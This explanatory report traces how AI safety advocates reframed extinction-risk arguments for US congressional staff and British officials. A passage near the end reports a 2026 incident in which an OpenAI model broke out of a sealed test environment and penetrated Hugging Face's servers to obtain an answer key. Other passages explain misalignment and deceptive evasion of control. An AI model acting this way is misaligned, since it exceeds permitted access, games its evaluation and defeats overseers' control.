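# How AI safety advocates changed their language for legislators and civil servants

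## The vocabulary, the advocates and the offices they addressed

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press governments to guard against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, above all the danger that future systems escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. They include computer science professors and people who run small non-profits. Many learned to argue about AI on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), years before parliaments took an interest. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators and officials began looking for advice on AI, and these advocates addressed them in a vocabulary and style of argument that few people outside the forums knew. From 2023 on, in Washington, London, Sacramento and Brussels, many advocates gave up that vocabulary, and some also changed what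 they argued.

### The forums and their habits of argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, some 700 blog posts he had written on how to reason well. In LessWrong's guide for new users, the lead moderator describes the forum's purpose as perfecting human rationality, and adds in a footnote that Yudkowsky also hoped better reasoners would think better about AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them rank AI among the most serious threats. The two forums share writers and habits.

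The topic was harder to discuss in universities. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Canadian legislators that for most of his time in the field, his colleagues treated human extinction from AI as taboo and feared that raising it would hurt their careers. People who wanted to discuss it talked largely among themselves and developed their own shorthand.

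Outsiders tend to notice the stated probabilities first. LessWrong's moderator recommends "a 1% chance or lower" where another writer would call an event extremely unlikely. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a set of guidelines posted on the forum, explains the preference with an anecdote. The members of a group agreed that an outcome had "a very real chance" of happening, but later interviews showed that one of them had meant 20 per cent and another 80. Numbers would have exposed the disagreement at once. They would also have let someone check, over many forecasts, whether the things a speaker calls 20 per cent likely happen about one time in five. But a number may be only a hunch, and a legislator who hears the figure alone may take it for a calculation. In one of the guidelines' model sentences, the speaker admits to "sort of making up numbers here" before settling on less than ten per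 cent.

Coined terms mark distinctions that ordinary words blur. Many posts on the EA Forum open with a line headed "epistemic status", telling readers how far to trust what follows. "Confidence level" would cover part of this. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the forum, suggests listing qualifications, likely biases, hours of work and the people who checked the draft, so a physicist and a hobbyist who feel equally sure of a claim would write very different lines. The explainer concedes that the phrase can disorient newcomers. One commenter gave the example of a writer who was not very sure of a note typed at 2:40 in the morning, and proposed the heading "How sure I am of this" instead.

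All this assumes a reader who already knows the background material. LessWrong's members expect each other to know ideas from the Sequences, much as mathematicians at a conference expect each other to know calculus, and the moderator lists a tolerance for "reading a lot" among the traits of people who will like the site. According to *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a short phrase that reminds an expert of a complicated idea seems perfectly clear to a novice, who builds the wrong idea from it.

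The terms below recur throughout the cases. The first four are widely used on the forums and in the research community around them, and the last four appear mostly in government documents.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X-risk (existential risk) | A risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects |
| Alignment, misalignment | Whether an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend; misalignment is the failure to do so |
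| P(doom) | A person's own stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe |
| Superintelligence | AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work |
| Frontier AI | The most capable general-purpose AI models of the day; laws usually mark them off by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making them |
| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system |
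| Catastrophic risk | In recent US bills, a risk of harm above a stated number of deaths or amount of damage |
| Systemic risk | The EU AI Act's category for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models |

### A forum sentence in plain English

The following sentence is invented, but a regular reader of LessWrong would find nothing odd in it:

> I put AI x-risk this century at about 20%, mostly from inner misalignment. We can't verify what goals a superintelligence ends up with, and instrumental convergence makes most of them lethal.

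"Inner misalignment" means that the developers train for the right goal and the system learns a different one. "Instrumental convergence" is the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off. For someone who has never visited the forum, the sentence might run:

> Companies train AI systems to pursue certain goals, but training can produce a system with different goals, and nobody has a reliable way to check. A system far more capable than people could then take the land and energy people need to live and use them for its own purposes. I think there is about a one-in-five chance that this kills everyone, or leaves humanity permanently powerless, before 2100.

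The plain version is more than twice as long because it replaces each coined term with a description of the mechanism. This lets a listener dispute a particular step, for example by asking whether there is really no way to check, or why a machine would want land. A specialist who hears "inner misalignment" understands that the speaker is less worried about developers choosing a bad goal in the first place, but someone who hears only the plain version wouldn't know that this was the alternative. The plain version keeps the number, since "one in five" is ordinary English. If the speaker had warned of "serious risks" instead, the listener would have learned much less about what the speaker believes.

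Krueger's testimony in Canada is an example of such a translation. He explained that AI companies try to instil particular goals in their systems, "but we only know how to do this approximately", and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to use the resources people need for its own ends. He used the word "superintelligent" and immediately defined it as much smarter than people "across the board". He also told the legislators plainly that such systems were about five years away and that the risk was human extinction.

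### How outside advice reaches a decision

An advocate who asks to see a member of Congress usually meets a staffer, an aide who advises the member. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue by Akash and hath, describes meetings that the advocate Akash Wasil held in 2023. It lists the usual ranks of staffers from most to least influential: chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, then interns and fellows. Wasil mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents.

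The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) draws on 1,377 job advertisements, which give a fair idea of what these staff do. A legislative assistant covers between one and nine policy areas, drafts bills and amendments, writes memos and talking points, and meets advocacy groups. Offices ask for up to two years' experience in Congress and the ability to explain policy in accessible terms. Correspondents, generally in entry-level posts, mostly answer letters from constituents. The legislative director leads the team and briefs the member on all policy matters, while the chief of staff advises on priorities and strategy.

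Staff therefore pass an argument about AI up through the office by retelling it. The assistant hears it, writes a memo, and persuades a director who has other memos to read; the member may get a few sentences. If the assistant can't explain a term to the director, the term goes no further. So experienced lobbyists bring a leave-behind, a short printed brief for the office to keep, and sometimes a model bill, draft legislation that an outside group writes for a legislator to adopt. Many of the staffers Wasil met asked him for draft legislation.

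British MPs have smaller teams than senators. In *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, a written answer on how the Commons funds its members' offices, Nichols (2026) explained that the core budget assumes five full-time staff, though many MPs employ more. Officials have told the UK Parliament that some offices use part-time contracts to employ ten or more people on the same budget. The Senate advertisements describe legislative directors who manage 12 to 18 legislative staff alone. An MP's team also includes caseworkers, who take up constituents' problems with public agencies, so an MP may well have nobody to spare for AI.

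Civil servants have a different difficulty, because even those who fully accept the worry about AI can't act on it until someone supplies a category, a power and a budget. The category determines which systems or companies a rule covers. The power determines what the state may do to them, such as demanding documents, testing a model or refusing a licence, and each of these needs a basis in law. The budget pays the people who do the testing. The term "misalignment" supplies none of the three, while "frontier AI", which the British government took up in 2023, at least supplies a category. Wasil met the same difficulty when he tried to sketch a licensing regime and had to ask himself which part of the US government would house it and what information it would assess. In Washington, one committee can authorise an agency to hire model testers, but the separate appropriations committees decide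 each year whether to pay for them.

Officials can also use an advocate's vocabulary to identify the advocate's camp. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, urged lawmakers to infer the motives of the various AI camps from their language, since one camp speaks of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and others of security or economics. They called the safety camp "doomsayers" and thought its scenarios sounded like science fiction; they sympathised with critics of present harms such as racist policing. To a staffer who has read them, "x-risk" is a sign of the speaker's camp as well as a piece of jargon. Adopting another camp's vocabulary does not make an advocate look neutral, either, since Schneier and Sanders also described a camp of "warriors" who speak of national security, and suspected some of them of serving technology tycoons and defence contractors.

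### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that advocates could cite in any office. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders. The statement's list of signatories also includes Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the House of Representatives.

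The centre says in its preamble that it kept the statement short because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. A succinct statement might make that easier and let experts see how many others shared the concern. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he had not wanted to dilute the message by pushing "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". In March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than a thousand people signed it, but few were from the leading laboratories. The May statement asked for nothing so specific, and the heads of three of those laboratories signed it.

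The sentence could attract such a broad group because it contains no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no remedy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one per cent and favours voluntary standards could sign it alongside someone who puts it at ninety and wants a ban. It could not persuade the sceptics in Roose's report, who thought the technology too immature to pose an existential threat and worried more about biased and incorrect answers, because it came with names but no argument. The names are still useful to a legislative assistant, who can repeat them in a memo without explaining neural networks.

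Krueger, who says he initiated the statement, described it to the Canadian legislators as a watershed. Wasil, who had helped draft it, mentioned it in his meetings after its release. Another signatory wrote in a LessWrong comment that they showed the full text and selected names on a slide in almost every talk to government officials, business leaders or charities.

*Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement posted on LessWrong the same day, used different vocabulary. The hope was to bring "AI x-risk further into the overton window" (the range of opinions people can voice without losing respectability) and to "improve epistemics" (how well people form their beliefs).

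### Words, genre and claim

The public statement differed from the LessWrong announcement mainly in wording. It replaced "x-risk" with "extinction" but expressed nearly the same belief. A fair test of whether an advocate has changed only the words is whether the same facts would refute both versions.

Advocates change genre when they restate a belief in another kind of document, say by turning a long essay with notes on confidence and replies to objections into a one-page leave-behind or a model bill. A bill has to state whom it binds, what they must do and what happens if they refuse, so its drafter must settle questions that the essayist could leave open, even if nobody's opinion about AI has changed.

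A change of claim alters what the advocate asserts. "AI may escape human control and kill everyone" and "AI may help terrorists build a weapon" can both be true, but evidence against one doesn't refute the other, and they require different remedies. Screening a model's customers may stop a terrorist, for example, but it won't stop a model from resisting its developers.

Changes of claim are often mistaken for changes of wording. A bill on "catastrophic risk" can set its threshold at a number of deaths far short of extinction, though the term sounds like a politer name for x-risk. Even "extinction" is narrower than "x-risk", because it leaves out futures in which people survive without any say in what happens to them. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, made a stronger claim than the statement did on the day it was released. The signatories had ranked priorities, but the headline of the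 center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compared the size of the dangers.

An advocate can also mislead without changing any claim, by putting their greatest fear ninth in a list of ten. Wasil calls the opposite practice "high-directness advocacy", which means trying mainly to convey what one believes rather than a set of beliefs "that will land well with your audience". Directness in this sense has little to do with jargon. Krueger used hardly any and held nothing back, and a speaker who knew all the forum terms could still fail to mention a P(doom) of 50 per cent. Wasil thought advocates in Washington were under too much pressure to be indirect, though he accepted that some would lose influence if they said everything they believed.

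## The first AI safety meetings in Congress, 2023

Akash Wasil began working on AI policy for the Center for AI Safety in March 2023, two months before it published the extinction statement. His projects included helping to answer a consultation on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. He had ideas about how the government might oversee the most capable models and wanted to know how people in Congress would react to them, so he asked between 10 and 20 specialists in AI governance for advice. He says in the dialogue by Akash and hath that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and that the few who had did not discuss the dangers of AI. Several urged him to go to Washington, though one fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to.

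In the comments under Akash and hath's dialogue, Wasil explained that most people in the field did research and rarely met policymakers. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many also believed anyone who mentioned extinction to an official would look crazy. Wasil was unsure how justified that fear had ever been. One commenter knew of someone who had made a promising start in government but left for research because the AI safety community had no policies for them to push. Another commenter had tried policy work in Washington as early as 2018 and blamed their own failure on being "socially inept".

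Members of Congress knew little about AI at the time. In April 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of three members with a computer science degree, rated his understanding of AI at about five out of ten. Lawmakers complained that Congress had hardly any experts on the subject (Raasch, 2023, *AI can 'kill us,' but some in Congress don't even know how*).

### How the meetings ran

Wasil had done little policy work before. To prepare, he read histories of Congress and rehearsed with policymakers he knew, asking them for blunt criticism. Then he emailed staffers who handled technology policy, with a line or two about the center and another about the NTIA consultation. Enough replied that he held 50 to 70 meetings in May and June, mostly in the congressional office buildings or over Zoom. He doubts he could have arranged so many on any other subject.

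He usually began by asking whether the staffer had questions about AI or would rather hear what he was working on, and most wanted him to start. He introduced himself and the center, said he was focusing on "global security risks from advanced AI", sketched his ideas for the NTIA and then paused. After 30 May he could also cite the extinction statement. Some staffers asked more about extinction, while others asked about deepfakes or how the country could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many were grateful to meet someone who would explain what a large language model is and how many companies build the most capable ones.

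"Global security risks" is plain English, but a staffer could take it to mean Chinese weapons, terrorists using a chatbot, or machines that nobody can switch off. The extinction statement made clear the scale of the worry, but not which of these risks Wasil had in mind.

He had expected ridicule, such as "That sounds like sci-fi", but met very little. Most staffers had no firm opinion. Many said they could see how AI might threaten global security. Some brought up science fiction themselves, in sympathy with his concerns, and said, in his paraphrase, that they were already worried about AIs like Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

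Wasil found that staffers who agreed with him seldom asked whether they should work on the problem themselves, as people on the forums often do once they are convinced that something threatens human survival. The staffers told him they were glad someone else was thinking about it, but that neither they nor their member of Congress would take it up. He had translated the forums' vocabulary well enough for them to accept the premise, but they had many other priorities and a boss who answered to voters.

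Staffers wanted material they could use. Many asked for a short draft bill, in particular one setting out the licensing regime he had in mind for the most capable models. He didn't have one, though he later helped draft legislation at the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group. The response to the NTIA was more than 20 pages long, and he later wished it had been much shorter. About halfway through the trip, he started bringing a printed one-page summary, which he would have liked to have from the first day, along with some business cards.

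Congressional aides have given other people similar advice. A group of AI safety volunteers studying how citizens can influence Congress held ten discussions with current and former staff. They concluded that a message should make one polite request and explain it briefly, so that a junior staffer can easily summarise it for the boss. They also cited a survey in which 94 per cent of offices found a one- or two-page summary helpful after a meeting. The discussions were mainly about how offices handle letters and visits from constituents, so they support Wasil's advice about length but don't show whether staffers mind the word "extinction".

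### What his counts can support

About a tenth of the offices told Wasil that their member was very interested and was thinking of introducing a bill or taking a central part in someone else's. Most of the others had no capacity or wish to lead on AI. He estimated that roughly four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. That is about one such staffer for every 12 to 18 meetings. According to an earlier version of the dialogue, they were one Republican and three Democrats. Wasil also met two members of Congress through their staff.

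Wasil warns that his impressions of success may be too positive, because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them that a meeting was a waste of time. He puts more weight on what staffers did afterwards. Some sent him work their offices were drafting, introduced him to colleagues or kept writing with questions. These are better signs than friendliness, since introducing an ill-informed visitor to the boss can hurt a staffer's reputation. Only a minority of meetings led to this kind of follow-up, but he thinks they accounted for most of the trip's value.

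The commenter who had tried the work in 2018 was more sceptical, arguing that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet and that their offices hire people who are good at pretending to listen. The commenter was also astonished that Wasil had not mentioned committees, and Wasil agreed that they were extremely important. The full House or Senate normally debates a bill only after a committee has taken it up and voted on it, and the committee's chair can block it by keeping it off the agenda. A bill therefore needs a committee member who treats it as a priority and a chair who doesn't object. In 2023 it also needed support from both parties, because Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate.

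The meetings are good evidence that an advocate could raise extinction with staffers in 2023 without being ridiculed, but they give little indication of whether Congress would act. They also can't show which words worked best, because Wasil gave much the same introduction each time and nobody else was visiting similar offices with a blunter or milder one.

### Loss of control on a longer list

Wasil "typically didn't emphasize" loss of control or superintelligence. He also said little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He included these dangers in a longer list of threats, but they were rarely the main thing he wanted a staffer to remember. In a comment, he recalled basing the list on an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. It covered dangers that people tend to find less speculative, such as criminals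 misusing AI or competitors cutting corners to stay ahead, as well as the more speculative danger of "rogue AIs".

There is a decent case for such a list, because a staffer who can't yet picture a machine escaping control may easily picture a terrorist asking one for help, and may then listen long enough to hear about the rest. Nothing on the list was false. But the staffer then has to summarize the meeting in a few lines, and is most likely to include the familiar items.

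Wasil later said that, given another chance, he would probably stress the threats he had played down. He had kept them in the background because he expected mockery, and by his own account none came, which gives him some reason to change his approach. But staffers may have been so receptive because he kept his strangest claims for those who asked.

Wasil gave a better reason in a review of the dialogue written after the 2024 election. By then, he thought, there was little use in telling officials that AI mattered greatly for national security, because they already accepted it. The problem was what they concluded from it. Wasil describes a "standard DC playbook" for dangerous new technologies, in which the United States develops the technology first so that no adversary can surprise it. That makes sense if the threat is a Chinese weapon, but if nobody can control the system, developing it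 first means that Americans lose control of it before anyone else does. A staffer could therefore agree with everything Wasil had said about global security and still support building the systems faster. According to Wasil, misalignment, which was on his longer list, is the main reason the playbook fails for AI.

His revised advice is to explain particular threats clearly, especially misalignment, and to bring draft legislative language or a memo that makes a specific request of a named agency. He wants more material written for what he calls a "reasonable newcomer", such as a national security expert whose boss has just told them to find out what is going on with advanced AI. He thinks too much writing on the subject is aimed at people who have been arguing about it for years.

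He still recommends adapting to the audience in one way, by arguing from American interests. American officials mostly judge an international agreement by what it does for those interests, so arguments from the good of "humanity" often fail to persuade them. An advocate who thinks an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone also thinks it would kill Americans, and can talk only about Americans without misleading a staffer about the danger.

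### The dispute over "high-directness advocacy"

Wasil used the phrase "high-directness advocacy" for trying mainly to convey what one really believes. It came out of his complaint that other people working on AI safety in Washington were too dismissive of newcomers and too protective of existing efforts. He said their culture made it harder for him to think clearly and discouraged him and his peers from being direct. He believed that it had slowed new policy work considerably. He would have liked experienced people to give newcomers tips and specific warnings, but he often met a general unease instead.

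Some of that unease was about Wasil. In the 2024 text of the dialogue, he says that rumours spread that he had gone to Congress without consulting others. He thought this unfair because he had talked to so many people beforehand, but he wished he had circulated a written account of his reasoning and the names of those he had consulted. The worry behind the rumours is understandable, because if one visitor makes a fool of himself in a Senate office, the staffer may not answer anyone else's email about AI safety. Wasil called fears about socially inept and politically incompetent newcomers "genuine and reasonable". He had also met many people who said they were interested in AI policy but lacked a basic grasp of the dangers it was meant to address.

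*tlevin's shortform*, posted on LessWrong in 2024, argued that advocates relied too much on the idea of the Overton window, hoping that a radical demand would make moderate ones seem normal. Such a demand can also make the person who voices it, their allies and all their ideas look unreasonable. According to the post, the more effective people in Washington look for small gains that are good in themselves and bring the larger goal closer. One example from the discussion that followed was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on their most capable models. A government office would collect this information and have the legal authority to do so. Advocates who wanted more could then ask the government to expand that office, which is easier than asking it to create one.

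Wasil replied that he had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world what annoyed them in meetings. None had complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. They disliked people who were uninformed or rude, wasted their time or had nothing tangible to ask for. The closest complaint was about people who thought their idea was great and got upset at the delay, not understanding that a committee and an appropriator had to approve it first. His opponent answered that more radical ideas need better explanations. People in Washington still brought up "bombing datacenters", from a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky was willing to contemplate air strikes on rogue data centres, as proof that the "doomers" were extreme or at least clumsy.

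Much of this disagreement disappears if beliefs are separated from requests. Wasil was defending candour about what an advocate believes, while his opponent was mostly warning against large demands. An advocate can tell a staffer that AI may well kill everyone and then ask only for a reporting requirement. The staffer may find the request oddly small, but nobody has misled them. The two sides still disagreed about whether hearing the belief makes a staffer less willing to grant the request, and their only evidence was their own conversations. Each also had a stake in the answer. Wasil was close to the blunter new groups. His opponent helped to allocate AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, which supported many established groups and was funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

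### Suspicion of the people and their money

By the autumn of 2023, some people in Washington objected to the advocates for reasons that had little to do with their language. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups had formed within a few months, most of them linked to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. The Center for AI Safety, which it funded, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Another new group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, said it had already met two dozen lawmakers.

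Neither that name nor that of a third group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, refers to effective altruism. Daniel Colson, who led the institute, had once been active in the movement but was now keeping his distance, after prosecutors charged one of its biggest donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud. Colson was open about his subject, telling Matsakis that his group focused on "what AI lab leaders call the development of superintelligence". Attributing the term to lab leaders was shrewd, because it associated a word from the forums with the heads of large companies. Matsakis saw all these groups as part of one ideological tradition and thought lawmakers would need to hear from people outside it.

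In December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported on the arrival of effective altruists in Washington. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* quotes his description of "a small army of adherents" dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. It also quotes an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the movement's funders "an epic infiltration". Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that advises the government, had long-standing ties to effective altruism. Until the end of 2023, he also sat on a trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic. Members of Congress had begun to voice concern about a possible research partnership between RAND and the federal standards agency.

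The phrase "epic infiltration" is evidence of little more than anger from at least one person in the field. Because the researcher is anonymous, nobody can check whether they had lost a grant to the newcomers or seen them push better work aside. Either is possible, since biosecurity was one of the fields that the movement's donors funded most heavily.

Some of the critics who gave VentureBeat their names had a commercial interest, because their companies compete with Anthropic, which has many ties to effective altruism. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, did not think large language models posed an existential threat and mocked effective altruists for trying to put a number on how much good they do. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs saw some thoughtful attention to responsible use among them and some "less grounded fear-mongering". Marek Posard, a military sociologist, is harder to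 dismiss as a rival because he worked at RAND itself. He called the philosophical debates about AI a distraction that rested on a small group's assumptions about the world.

Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, disputed the claim that effective altruists had infiltrated Washington. He said officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into" policy circles, and were not being duped. Beall now ran a company that sells AI testing and education to government, so he had reason to defend officials' competence. Even so, his remark is a useful correction to both advocates and critics, who tended to assume that Washington had no ideas about AI before the advocates arrived.

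In the same article, Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, raised an objection that plainer language would not have answered. He argued that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk "pales into insignificance". He worried about election disinformation and how ordinary use of AI affects children, and had seen little interest in such things from effective altruists. Saying "extinction" provokes this objection at least as strongly as saying "x-risk". An advocate can answer it only by arguing that Congress has time for both kinds of risk, or that the larger danger should come first.

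Suspicion of motives could also work in the advocates' favour. Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, gave an interview to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, on the day the extinction statement came out. In *We Need an AI Geneva Convention, Says Rep. Moulton*, he calls the statement "a meaningful warning" because it came from the industry leaders who stood to profit most from AI. He said everyone should pay attention if those leaders were willing to curtail their own business. He was judging the message by what its signers stood to lose, so a donor-funded think tank could not have impressed him in the same way.

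The EA label seems to have become a liability. In the May 2024 text of his dialogue, Wasil wrote that it was "a very EA thing" to hear of an existential risk and consider working on it. The current text has "a very rare thing". The "DC AI safety community" has become "folks working on AI security issues", "mainstream EAs" are now "mainstream thinkers", and the party affiliations of the four staffers are gone. Wasil gives no reason for these changes. His criticism of the community is intact, but a newcomer would now have trouble working out which community he means.

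### Ted Lieu's request for a named harm

In *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, published in the *New York Times* in January 2023, Lieu argued for a dedicated agency to regulate AI. He and his staff had needed more than two years to write a single bill on police use of facial recognition, and he explained that Congress could not possibly pass a separate law for every use of AI. An agency, he argued, could move faster and reverse decisions that turned out to be wrong. Lieu already understood the technology and signed the extinction statement, so his difficulties with legislation can't be put down to jargon or ignorance.

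By August he was more cautious. He told TIME that Congress was still in the early stages but could already legislate on "certain discrete problems". His examples included a bill to stop AI from launching a nuclear weapon by itself. He wanted a commission of experts for the broader question, and he was wary of rules that would harm innovation if other countries did not adopt them too.

MeriTalk's *Congress Keying on Most Harmful AI Scenarios* reports that Lieu also sorted the dangers into three groups: systems that could destroy the world, systems that could kill individual people, and systems that do society some other harm. He described most AI, such as the software in a smart toaster that makes better bagels, as an ocean that Congress would leave alone, and said only a small lake needed rules. A legislative assistant could repeat this to a director after hearing it once. Lieu also put the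 destruction of the world first, whereas Wasil had tended to put it further down the list.

A category of risk was not specific enough to write a bill around. In 2024, when Lieu was co-chair of a House task force on AI, he told Politico that "maybe we should be scared" of frontier models, but that he would need more than fear to legislate. He wanted to know what threat or harm Congress would be trying to stop. The statement he had signed a year earlier did not specify one. Wasil's explanation of misalignment would have shown him how harm could happen, but it could not have given him an example of it happening.

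By then, companies were lobbying Congress too. Politico described a campaign, led by IBM and Meta, which argued that AI was above all a business opportunity and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, had talked with IBM and its allies for months. He called licences for frontier AI, the policy Wasil had promoted in Congress, "the wrong path", and said that the real dangers of AI did not include an army of evil robots. It is hard to say how much of the hesitation in Congress came from the advocates' failure to name a harm and how much from the companies' warnings about strict rules.

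Lieu's position later hardened. In *Congress MUST Regulate AI NOW!* (2025), his office's announcement of a talk he had given in Los Angeles, he called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible. He drew a comparison with the 1930s, when Congress strengthened drug regulation after a medicine containing antifreeze killed more than 100 people. This time, he wanted Congress to act before people died. He still divided the dangers of AI into the same three groups.

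By the following summer, Lieu had incidents to cite. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and penetrated the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answer key. Lieu wrote that the model meant no harm and was "just trying to finish its homework". He then imagined sending his son to buy a gallon of milk with $4 when the price had risen to $5. His son would come home without milk, but an AI agent fixed on its goal might rob a bank to make up the difference.

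This is the old forum argument that a capable system may pursue its assigned goal in ways its makers never wanted, but Lieu makes it without the forum's terms. He does not mention extinction or any advocacy group. With Nathaniel Moran, a conservative Republican from Texas, he had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier AI companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow a model that posed a catastrophic risk or, as a last resort, to shut it down. To support the bill, Lieu cites the companies' own disclosures, an improvised government order that had taken two Anthropic models offline that June, and a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported the requirement.

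## How Britain adopted "frontier AI" and "loss of control"

While Wasil was talking to staffers in Washington, the British government was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its officials needed terms that ministers, companies and foreign governments could all accept. They chose "frontier AI" for the systems under discussion and "loss of control" for the danger that most worried the forums. Both phrases have since become common in international documents on AI.

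### From a white paper to a taskforce

Researchers were already writing about models "at the frontier" in the spring of 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) turned the metaphor into a category for regulators. It defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". (A foundation model learns from a very broad range of data and can be adapted to many tasks; the models behind ChatGPT are examples.) Its examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. A footnote reworded the forums' worry about misalignment, saying that some researchers think deceptive systems might be the default result of current training methods.

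The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and people from institutes that study extreme risks. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and possibly licences. They said they chose the term "frontier AI" partly to avoid confusion with "general-purpose AI", which the EU's draft AI Act already used. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

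Advocates openly weighed the merits of "frontier". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 EA Forum post, compared six terms for people trying to improve government policy. "Superintelligence" sounded like science fiction to many people, and so did "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. "Frontier" seemed to go down well in Washington, at least among Democrats. As evidence, the post cited President Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a more recent bill called the Endless Frontier Act. But one person associated the word with American expansion and colonialism, and advocates who used the AI companies' favourite term might seem sympathetic to those companies. The post's default was "advanced AI", which is neutral but raises the question of how advanced.

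The post is good evidence of how advocates chose their words, but its examples are American and it doesn't show that British officials had the same reasons. The British government first set up a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had written a newspaper article about "God-like AI", a phrase the post's author considered powerful but risky because it might make some people keener to build it. By the autumn the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

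### A category without a doctrine

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published in October 2023 to prepare for the summit, kept the term but removed danger from its definition. It defined frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that are useful for many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Anyone who used the term as Anderljung and colleagues did was also saying that a model might seriously threaten public safety. Under the British definition, a Treasury official who thought talk of extinction absurd could still agree that GPT-4 was one of the most advanced models of the day. Officials could then discuss the danger separately, with as many qualifications as they liked.

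The definition also covered only a few firms, so civil servants knew which ones to contact. The discussion paper names OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as frontier AI companies, and puts the cost of developing the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds, which few others could afford. In a statement to the UK Parliament about the summit, a minister reported that the government had encouraged leading frontier AI organisations to publish their safety policies.

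The term was much less useful as a legal category. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their own definition was too imprecise for regulation, and suggested starting with models trained on more than some very large amount of computing power. The word "today's" makes the British definition ambiguous. If it refers to the autumn of 2023, every later model as capable as GPT-4 is frontier AI, however ordinary it has become. If it refers to the date on which the definition is applied, a model stops being frontier AI once enough better ones appear, though it is no less dangerous than before.

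Officials themselves were inconsistent about what counted as "frontier AI". The UK Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) first counts the leading models of October 2023 as frontier AI, but later says that future systems will need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". The inconsistency mattered little at the summit because no one there faced fines.

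The annex refers to "the government's chosen definition" without giving a reason for the choice, but it does explain why it avoids basing its analysis on AGI. Experts disagreed about what would count as AGI, and the risks from a model depend on what it can do and how people use it, whether or not it matches humans at most tasks. The annex therefore frames its analysis "in terms of capabilities". This was sensible, since a model could help someone make a weapon even if it was very bad at many other jobs.

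The new vocabulary had an easy route into Whitehall. Shahar Avin, Lewis Ho and Anton Korinek, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, were among the more than 50 experts who contributed to the annex, and their co-author Sara Hooker reviewed the discussion paper. The acknowledgements don't show who suggested which words. The reviewers also included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, so officials did not consult only people who feared extinction.

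### One danger among several

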